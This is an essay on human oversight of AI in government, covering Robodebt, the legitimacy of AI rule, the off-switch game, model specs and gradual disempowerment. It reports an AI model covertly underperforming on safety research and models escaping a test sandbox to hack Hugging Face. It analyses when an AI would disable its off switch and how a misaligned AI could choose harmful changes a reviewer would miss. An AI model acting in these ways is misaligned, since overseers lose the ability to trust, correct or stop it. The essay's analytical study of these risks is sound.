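In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. American safety investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to guard against inattention. The car's software, they found, did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received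 three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for rare events for hours. Only she faced criminal charges. A benefits officer who signs hundreds of automated decisions a day could end up in a similar position.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Critics like Green explain why oversight fails, and other researchers have tried to say what would make it work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise. An overseer is effective only if all four hold:

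- **Causal power:** they can intervene in a way that reduces the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
- **Self-control:** they are in charge of their own actions, and are not exhausted, for example.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

The conditions explain much of what went wrong in Robodebt. Taylor knew about the false debts and wanted to correct them, but she lacked the causal power to do so. Senior officials had the power to stop the scheme, and some had seen the legal warnings, so they mostly lacked the right intention. Training staff to understand the software better would have fixed neither problem. The Dutch court tested whether Uber's reviewers had information and authority, which closely match the first two conditions.

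Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three things overseers might do, in order of increasing difficulty: take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it well enough that the two together decide better than either would alone (complementarity). Only the best 10% of bail judges seem to have achieved complementarity.

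The framework also separates oversight of single decisions from oversight of the whole system and from checks that the system follows the law. This helps because some errors are nearly invisible one case at a time. An officer who reviews 30 debts a week may see three that look odd and assume that the recipients made mistakes. An analyst who compares 30,000 debts could notice that the odd ones mostly belong to people with irregular work, and a lawyer could ask whether the law allows averaging at all. Lawyers did ask this about Robodebt, but asking wasn't enough, so the system and legal checks help only if somebody has to act on what they find.

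The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Skitka and colleagues' results on accountability suggest that motivation matters, and research on attention supports the condition about self-control. But nobody has shown that meeting all four conditions is enough in a real court or public office. Epistemic access may be the hardest condition to meet. Shi and colleagues' raters could reject Sonnet's answers, but they missed most of its errors because they could not recognise them. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, and list what to do in those cases as an open question.

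A small study by Faas and colleagues suggests how the work might be organised better. In four workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study looked at how people experienced the task, so it does not show which approach would catch the most errors.

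A public office could test its proposed form of review on past cases whose correct answers it knows, then assign new cases at random to officials with and without the AI, as Dane County did with its bail score. That would provide the kind of evidence Green wants. But even a careful trial could miss errors that nobody has defined as errors. For example, a test of how accurately Robodebt calculated its averages might have found nothing wrong.

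## Does better judgement give an AI the right to govern?

Robodebt would have been unlawful even if its figures had been right, but a parliament can change the law. If an AI came to judge public questions better than voters, ministers and officials do, a parliament might consider giving it power openly and legally. Whether the parliament should do so depends partly on whether being right more often is enough to give the AI legitimacy, the property that entitles a decision-maker to decide for others.

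### The case for a better ruler

Suppose a transport minister decides each year which roads to repair and what speed limits to set, and an AI could make these decisions at the same cost but prevent 150 more deaths a year. The people who would die because the minister stayed in charge never agreed to bear the minister's mistakes, and few could have avoided them, because almost everyone has to use the roads.

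Jason Brennan makes a general argument of this kind in *Against Democracy* (2016), which defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He compares voters to jurors. If jurors convict a man without considering the evidence, the state has no right to punish him, even though the law gave them the power to decide. Voters also hold power over other people's lives and property, and most know little about politics, partly because a single vote hardly ever changes a result. Brennan concludes that people have a claim to competent government. He considers remedies such as an exam for voters and a system in which a statistical model estimates what the public would have chosen if it had been well informed.

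One of the worst problems with a voting exam is that wealthy and well-educated groups would pass more often and gain power over everyone else. Rule by an AI would avoid this because no group of citizens would have more votes than another, but whoever controlled the AI might have far more power than any voter.

Brennan's argument is more about who should lose power than about why anyone must obey the replacement. Joseph Raz's theory of authority addresses the second question. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. For example, drivers already have a strong reason not to kill anyone. If the AI's speed limits help them avoid killing people better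 than their own judgement does, the AI meets Raz's main condition.

On Raz's account, an AI has authority only over the matters and people it helps, so it might have authority over speed limits but not over schools. Raz also requires that deciding correctly matter more than deciding for oneself, which rules out letting an AI choose someone's husband. It is harder to say whether a nation's choice of its own future is more like setting a speed limit or choosing a husband.

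Critics such as Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012), doubt that the service conception explains democratic authority at all. Many people believe that a fair vote binds even a citizen who would have chosen better. If they are right, good judgement is not the only source of authority, and an AI's better judgement would have to outweigh the claim to authority that voters already have.

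### Replies that doubt the AI is better

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", the idea that a small group of wise people should rule. Guardians would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge and a lasting wish to serve the public, and Dahl thought no group had shown it had all three. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. If it did, opponents of rule by AI would need a different argument.

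Dahl's point about moral knowledge is harder to answer. Suppose that preventing those 150 deaths requires lower speed limits, which add six minutes a day to the journeys of a million people who commute 230 days a year. Together they lose 23 million hours, or about 153,000 hours for each life saved. An AI may calculate this more accurately than any official, but the figure does not show whether the exchange is worth making. An AI might turn out to be better at such moral choices too, but people have no independent way to check, as McGrath argued about moral experts. A track record can show only how well an AI achieves goals that people have already chosen.

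In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the grounds that a large and diverse group can make better decisions than a few experts, because its members see different parts of a problem and make different mistakes. One mathematical result behind her argument, which follows from the formula for bias and noise, is that averaging a group's estimates removes the noise and leaves only the bias.

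Suppose a bridge will cost €100 million, and three citizens estimate €80 million, €100 million and €150 million. Their average of €110 million is off by only €10 million, although two of them are off by €20 million and €50 million. When a group's members disagree, the squared error of their average estimate is always smaller than the average of their individual squared errors. An outsider may still do better than the group. Software that estimated €95 million would be closer than the citizens' average.

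Condorcet's jury theorem is a similar result about voting. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, which would beat an AI that is right 95% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, and that experts could benefit from the theorem by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and people may dispute that when the vote is about values.

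Landemore's argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI would outperform a well-informed public, especially when citizens know things the AI does not. But if an AI did perform better, the argument would no longer favour letting the public decide, though it might still favour asking the public for its views.

### Replies that grant it

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others. He imagines telling such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A passenger who knows the city best, for example, still has no right to grab the wheel. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

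The reply exposes a missing step in the argument for AI rule, but it does not rule out filling that step. Estlund describes a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. He thinks the passenger must obey even without having agreed to, because refusing to agree would be wrong. A supporter of AI rule could say that 150 avoidable deaths a year are an emergency of the same kind. But the attendant's authority is brief and covers a task whose value no sensible person disputes. Estlund holds that political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A long public record might persuade all of them that an AI can prevent road deaths, but it is hard to imagine any record persuading them all that an AI is right about abortion.

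Philip Pettit's objection applies however accurate the AI is. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life. A slave whose kind master never hits him is still unfree, because the master could do so at any time. Similarly, an AI that nobody could overrule would dominate its citizens even if every decision it made were good for them. Citizens would avoid this domination if they could effectively challenge and remove the AI.

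Someone could accept Pettit's account of freedom and still give up some freedom to save 150 lives a year. Existing governments also have some unchecked power, so the comparison is between two imperfect rulers. But Pettit's argument shows that people would lose some freedom under AI rule, however well the AI judged.

Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires people who hold political power to justify its most basic uses with reasons that citizens can understand and reasonably accept. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic version of this requirement, because nobody can see how they work. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that showing why a decision was right does not show that the proper body made it in the proper way.

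Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to understand an AI's reasoning. It may be opaque because nobody has good enough tools to inspect it, which engineers may be able to fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow it even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligent AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since restricting the AI to reasoning that people can follow would remove its advantage.

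That is too pessimistic for some decisions. Mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found. Similarly, an AI might design a junction that no engineer had thought of, then show in a few steps why cars' paths would no longer cross there. Public reason is a serious objection when an AI cannot explain a decision this way, as when it lowers a speed limit because of a pattern in nine million journeys that nobody can put into words.

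John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applied these concerns to algocracy, a system in which algorithms shape and constrain public decisions. Danaher argued that legitimate procedures must let people take part and understand what is happening, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens both. He doubted that refusing to use such algorithms or making them easier to oversee would fully solve the problem. A minister who signs every recommendation because she cannot assess any of them has created an algocracy, even though no AI formally rules. She will find it harder to refuse a recommendation as the system's record improves.

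### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Nobody stated this assumption because it had always been true. Citizens need this similarity to follow public reasons, to recognise when a ruler is abusing power and, on Raz's view, to judge whether obeying has helped them.

To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dismiss it and must renew its mandate regularly, and it is at least trying to do what they asked. Rost applies six tests, first to human institutions and then to this AI. A structural failure is one that would occur however engineers built it:

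| Test | Human example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess its justifications? | A secret risk score used in Wisconsin sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility: can people correct or stop it? | Roman dictators, appointed for six months at most | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
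| Non-domination: can the governed challenge and control it? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience: can government continue if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

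The most original part of Rost's argument is that the checks on a superintelligent AI would all weaken at once, because each requires people to evaluate the AI's performance independently. The AI might also be the only one able to tell whether the measures of its success were good. With a central bank, the other checks still work if one is weak. The bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else.

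An obvious objection is that the AI was bound to fail, because Rost took the tests from democratic theory and applied them to an AI defined as far beyond human ability. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions. This shows that the tests can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are a fair standard for a different kind of ruler. Rost also treats failure on any one test as disqualifying, while admitting that existing institutions do not fully pass all six. A parliament deciding whether to use an AI would want to know whether the AI did worse on the tests than whatever it would replace.

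The verdict applies to a single AI that far exceeds people in many areas of government. Rost suggests that several AI systems checking one another might avoid some of the failures, and that any acceptable arrangement would probably have to be limited to areas where people can judge the results. Road safety might qualify because people can count deaths, although it is harder to work out how many the AI prevented.

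### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already give power to bodies that know more than they do. Few members of Congress could set a safe limit for a chemical in drinking water, so an agency does it. Judges who understand the chemistry no better than Congress then review the agency's decision. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from the American law on such agencies. The paper is mainly about using AI to govern AI, but the lessons also fit the transport example.

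One option is to give the AI a bounded mandate, much as the US Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power to an agency. A parliament could tell the AI to minimise road deaths within a fixed budget without lengthening the average journey by more than 2%. Elected representatives would then have decided how much time a life is worth, and the AI would only have to find the best way to meet those terms. The American rule is weaker than it sounds, since the Supreme Court did not strike down any federal law for breaking it between 1936 and 2025.

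Caputo also suggests reserving some matters for people. American courts require Congress to be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. For AI, he proposes that people design the rules on critical risk thresholds and autonomous military systems, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that designs them.

When an agency must give reasons for a decision, a court can review that decision even if it could not have made it itself. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the federal road safety agency, which had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The judges did not need to know which device was best to see that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. Agencies must also give the reasons they actually acted on, a requirement that is difficult to enforce on an AI that can write a plausible justification for almost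 anything. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's workings and reasoning could eventually offer more assurance than courts get from human officials.

Public comment brings in facts that an expert may lack. Before a new speed limit took effect, villagers could tell the AI that tractors cross the road after dark during the harvest, and they could also object to the limit. Caputo would require AI systems to consider such comments and answer them.

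Independent review has to cover the limits of the mandate as well as individual decisions. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, including laws that define the agencies' own powers. By the same logic, the transport AI should not decide whether its mandate covers railways.

Caputo calls these lessons preliminary, and the analogy has limits. Officials, unlike AIs, think much as judges do and can lose their jobs for lying. A court can notice a missing reason in a decision about airbags, but it might not notice one in a plan too complicated for anyone to follow, as Rost worries. Still, for a narrow task with measurable results, delegation answers Estlund's question better than Brennan's argument does. The AI would be boss because a parliament had put it in charge and could remove it. Its better judgement would be the parliament's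 reason for choosing it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the minister for public procurement, which covers contracts between the state and private companies. Diella had previously helped people obtain official documents online. Rama promised that it would make the awarding of contracts free of corruption. The idea is appealing because a human minister may favour companies run by relatives.

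The announcement did not explain what human oversight Diella would have or how the government would prevent anyone from manipulating it. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the title did not clearly transfer any power from people to the AI. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. Those suspicions were about people and do not show that Diella made a corrupt decision. But an AI with no relatives to favour gives little protection against corruption if the people who instruct it and supply its data have relatives to favour.

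### Helping people agree

AI can also help citizens reach their own decisions. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine searches for statements that a divided group can support. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members rank those statements, criticise the group's top choice, and then choose among revised versions.

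In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also acted as mediator, and was trained and offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI therefore beat motivated amateurs by a modest margin, but the researchers did not compare it with professionals.

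Members also came to agree with one another more. The gap between the larger and smaller sides' shares of the group grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups of five. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions, but it seemed to rise when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

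A system that seeks agreement could ignore the minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each side's opinions influenced the text. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. They had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the versions revised after members' criticism. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, and the system does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

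Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a government should not turn the output of such a system directly into law, even if the system can find what people would accept. Anyone can understand how a vote count treats people equally, but citizens cannot easily verify that a language model gave each opinion equal weight, and they cannot hold it responsible for its choice. If people came to believe that the model could identify their wishes better than they could, they would find it hard to contest the result, which Revel and Pénigaud call a new form of epistocracy. They want such tools to inform public debate while people keep the power to make binding decisions.

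The objection about verification gets stronger as the group grows. Five people can compare a statement with what they wrote, but nobody can easily do that for 1,000 people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. They could also vote on the final text in an ordinary ballot, and their votes would make it binding. The AI would still have influence through the options it drafted, as the officials who write referendum questions do now.

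### What the public would accept

Surveys suggest that people distinguish between using AI in government and being governed by it. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, about 70% of American adults wanted AI to play at least a small role in finding fraud in benefit claims, but far fewer wanted it to help decide how to govern the country. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge different ways of setting the EU's budget. Participants rated the process and results about equally good whether politicians decided alone or with suggestions from an AI, but gave lower ratings when the AI decided alone.

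Opinion also varies greatly between countries. In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. Most respondents had never used a capable chatbot, and their answers to such an unfamiliar question may reflect their opinion of politicians as much as their opinion of AI.

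Democracies also need the people who lose a vote to accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers that tested whether AI could help with this. An AI had interviewed people about their lives and their views on topics such as the minimum wage. Some participants could then explore a map of these people's predicted opinions and listen to their experiences. Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preference, but those who had used the map rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

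These ratings measure whether people feel that a decision is legitimate, which philosophers treat as a separate question from whether it is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state can have de facto authority, meaning that people generally obey because they believe it has the right to rule, without having that right. Hearing a neighbour describe life on the minimum wage may help someone accept a fair defeat, but it could also help a government win acceptance for an unfair one.

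## Why keep the last word with people if AI is usually right?

A parliament that puts an AI in charge of speed limits can keep the power to overrule it. If the AI is right far more often than the people who would overrule it, using that power may do more harm than good. The case for keeping the power depends partly on how well people would use it and partly on whether the AI is trying to achieve what they want.

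### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero, and a harmful action has a negative value. A person who judges perfectly stops only the harmful actions, so on average waiting is never worse than acting at once.

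Suppose an AI that manages a city's water network proposes changes to the pumps. Nine in ten save €10,000, and one in ten floods a street and costs €50,000. The average value of a change, in thousands of euros, is:

acting unchecked = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

with a perfect reviewer = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0 = 9

The veto is worth 5, although the AI is right 90% of the time. A real engineer will block some share b of the good changes and pass some share m of the bad ones:

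with a real reviewer = 9 × (1 − b) − 5 × m

If she blocks 5% of the good changes and passes 80% of the bad ones, the result is 8.55 − 4 = 4.55. Her veto then adds only €550 per change, before subtracting what the city pays her. Missing 80% is realistic, because after seeing Sonnet's suggestions, Shi and colleagues' raters were right on only about a fifth of the questions it got wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered imperfect people, but of a more helpful kind. Their "noisily rational" person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

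chance of allowing an action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

U is the action's value to the person, and β measures how erratic the person is. With β set at 10, the engineer would block 27% of the good changes but pass fewer than 1% of the bad ones, which gives an average value of about 6.5. The city therefore does better with a nervous reviewer who catches the disasters than with a relaxed one who misses most of them. But people also make mistakes when the stakes are high, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down a British jet.

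### Why a machine might accept a veto

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly asked whether a robot would leave its off switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it probably thinks the robot's plan is bad.

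If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the strength of this reason is:

incentive to wait = (variance of the robot's estimate × sensitivity of the person's decision) − (size of its average estimate × chance that the person overrules it)

Sensitivity means how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its true value rises. The robot's incentive to defer disappears if it is confident and the person's decisions have little to do with the action's value. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

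As an AI learns more about what people want and becomes much better than they are at achieving it, the reasoning that once led it to wait will increasingly lead it to go ahead. In a related result, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers cannot simply make the AI more uncertain, because an AI that doubts everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the AI's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the AI can learn only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

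### Competence without shared aims

The robot in the game has no aims of its own, but real experts do. A mechanic may know far better than a driver whether her brakes need replacing, but he also earns more if he replaces them. She can believe everything he tells her about how brakes wear and still want to decide what work he does on the car.

An AI can acquire aims that its developers did not intend, and these may not show in its ordinary results. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A high score on other tasks would not have revealed this. A veto would not have helped much either, because the power to block harmful proposals does not give a reviewer the good ones that the AI never made.

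Differing aims also make review harder. The engineer misses 80% of honest mistakes, some of which happen to be easy to spot. An AI that wanted a harmful change to go through would choose one she was likely to pass. If she passed every harmful change and still blocked 5% of the good ones, the average value would fall to 8.55 − 5 = 3.55, less than the 4 the city would get without her.

Having people approve each action is therefore a weak defence against an AI with bad aims. The power to stop or replace the whole system is more useful, because people can use it when they discover misconduct through other means, such as a log file or a complaint. That power also answers some of the worries about domination.

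### What developers require

Developers write human control into the rules they want their models to follow, rather than relying on an AI's uncertainty to keep people in control. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, but must stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

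Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. People have the last word under these rules, but OpenAI has more authority than users.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the spec's approach to bad decisions as warning people and then letting them go ahead. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide after reflection as his actual decision. The model must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and must report signs that oversight has failed. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have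 obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, guided by the idea that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in September. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

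These documents describe how companies want models to behave, but models do not always follow them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

### The cost of a permanent veto

If an AI does become trustworthy, keeping a human veto forever will lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the transport AI could prevent 150 deaths a year, but officials wrongly block a tenth of its improvements. About 15 more people would then die each year, and the public would gain nothing from the veto if the AI's aims and judgement are as good as they seem. The off-switch game supports this objection, because the official may be as poor a judge of the AI's decisions as the toddler is of the car's.

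The best reason to keep the last word with people is that they do not yet know whether the AI is trustworthy, and may be unable to take back the veto once they give it up. Suppose an AI with bad aims would cause 10,000 deaths if nobody could veto its decisions. If another year of scrutiny has a 1% chance of exposing such an AI in time, keeping the veto for that year saves 100 lives on average and loses 15. If the chance has fallen to 0.1%, it saves 10 lives on average and still loses 15. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but the example shows why people may have good reason to keep the veto today but not for ever.

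For routine decisions, a record can give a clearer answer. Reviewing each action is worthwhile only while:

share of bad actions × harm × share caught > share of good actions × benefit × share wrongly blocked

Suppose again that a good change to the water network is worth €10,000 and the engineer wrongly blocks 5% of them. The last column divides 3 by that share, the rule of thumb used earlier for AI agents:

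| Harm from a bad change | Bad changes caught | Review pays if the share of bad changes is above | Faultless changes needed to show it is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 20% | 4.8% | 63 |
| €50,000 | 90% | 1.1% | 273 |
| €50 million | 20% | 0.005% | 60,000 |

The fewer of the AI's mistakes the engineer catches, the sooner the city should stop asking her. But an AI that passed the first test might still flood a street with one in every 21 changes it makes. The city would then have as much reason to find a better reviewer, or to keep the AI from controlling the pumps, as to let the AI work alone.

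A faultless record is also weak evidence that an AI can be trusted unless someone other than the AI checks the results and any bad changes would have come to light. Even then, the AI may have behaved well only because people were watching or because it had no opportunity to misbehave. Developers can look for this by giving a model apparent opportunities to cheat and by studying its internal workings, but neither method yet provides nearly as much certainty as a checked proof.

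If the city loosens its control in stages, then after a good year it might stop approving each pump change but keep the power to shut the system down and run the network by hand. Giving up that power should take much stronger evidence, because the city could not easily reverse the decision if it was wrong.

### How sensible delegations can add up

The city's calculation covers one kind of decision in one place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many such delegations could together leave people with no influence over their own future, even if each one made sense when people chose it. This could happen without AI seizing power, and with every system doing exactly what its owner asked.

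Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and institutions also depend on people's work. They think most people underestimate the effect of this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

About 70% of American output goes to consumer spending, and for more than a century about 60% has gone to workers. A shopper can buy coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can afford it because she earns a wage too. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and then less reason to make what people want. In a mild version, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produced. In a severe version, AI-run businesses would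 outbid people for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people to pass on ideas and customs. A custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with their community. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments, so an idea might spread even if it left its human followers worse off. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could then easily prompt even other companies' models to behave like it.

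Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Soldiers can also refuse orders to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would have less reason to fear this.

Competition makes it hard for anyone to keep the last word with people. Suppose two delivery companies each earn a profit of 3% of revenue, and each spends 2% on having people review their AI's decisions. If one drops the review, it can cut its prices by 2% and earn about the same profit as before. The other must then drop its own review, lose customers, or match the lower price and earn a profit of only about 1%. Countries face similar pressure from rivals with automated armies and factories.

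The state might not protect people if the economy no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying, and citizens who live on state payments would rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that solving the problem in one institution can move it to another.

Dependence would also weaken the veto itself. In the water example, stopping the AI cost nothing. Suppose the city's engineers have since retired or lost their skills, so each time the city stops the AI it loses €40,000 from disrupted supplies. Even a perfect reviewer then raises the average value only from 4 to:

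0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

If stopping the AI cost more than €50,000, the city would do better to let it flood the street.

### The same mistake in many places

Delegation can also lead different institutions to make the same mistakes. Suppose every bank wrongly refuses 5% of the people who could repay a loan. If the banks' mistakes are independent, someone who could repay and applies to five banks has about a 3 in 10 million chance of being refused by all of them. If all five use the same AI with the same data, the chance is 5%. The banks are no less accurate on average, but they all refuse the same people.

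Large failures become more likely in the same way. If 100 cities each have a 1% chance of a serious water failure in a given year, there will be one such failure a year on average. If they all run the same software and a fault in it causes the failures, the average is still one a year, but there may be 99 years without a failure and one in which all 100 cities fail together and none can spare engineers to help its neighbours.

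Human decisions are not fully independent, since bank managers read the same credit files and follow the same fashions. One repair can also fix a shared system everywhere. Buying from different companies would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but perhaps by less than buyers expect, because Gemini and Sonnet made many of the same mistakes in Shi and colleagues' tests. A city will not discover this risk by testing its own system thoroughly, because the risk depends on what other cities have bought.

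### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He doubted that people had ever controlled these large systems and saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against people. He thought it more likely that many people would own AI and that checks and balances would last.

The point about collusion is weaker than it looks, because competition can push companies in the same direction without any agreement between them. Widespread ownership is a better answer, since people with a share in AI companies would keep an income and perhaps some influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports the mild version of their argument, that people would lose power, better than the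 severe version, that they would go hungry.

Critics can also question the premise that governments, economies and cultures are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. Even in a democracy, a majority that wants a company to close a data centre cannot be sure of getting its way, let alone quickly. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people while it was run by human officials, some of whom knew it was wrong.

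Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not claiming institutions are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument can still work with a weaker premise, that an institution's need for people limits how badly it can treat them. But the weaker that limit is today, the less people would lose if it disappeared. Where officials are corrupt or indifferent, a competent AI might serve the public better than they do.

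*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Making advanced chips takes stable governments and long supply chains, so a society in serious decline might be unable to keep improving AI. This is a good objection to the severe version, but it is weaker against the mild version, in which the economy is booming and only people's share of the decisions is shrinking.

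The largest uncertainty is whether AI will replace people in nearly all work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, which is why labour's share of American output stayed steady. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it can also learn the new tasks. That is plausible given how fast AI has improved, but they offer only a mechanism and historical comparisons, with no measurement showing that this replacement has begun.

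### Proposed remedies

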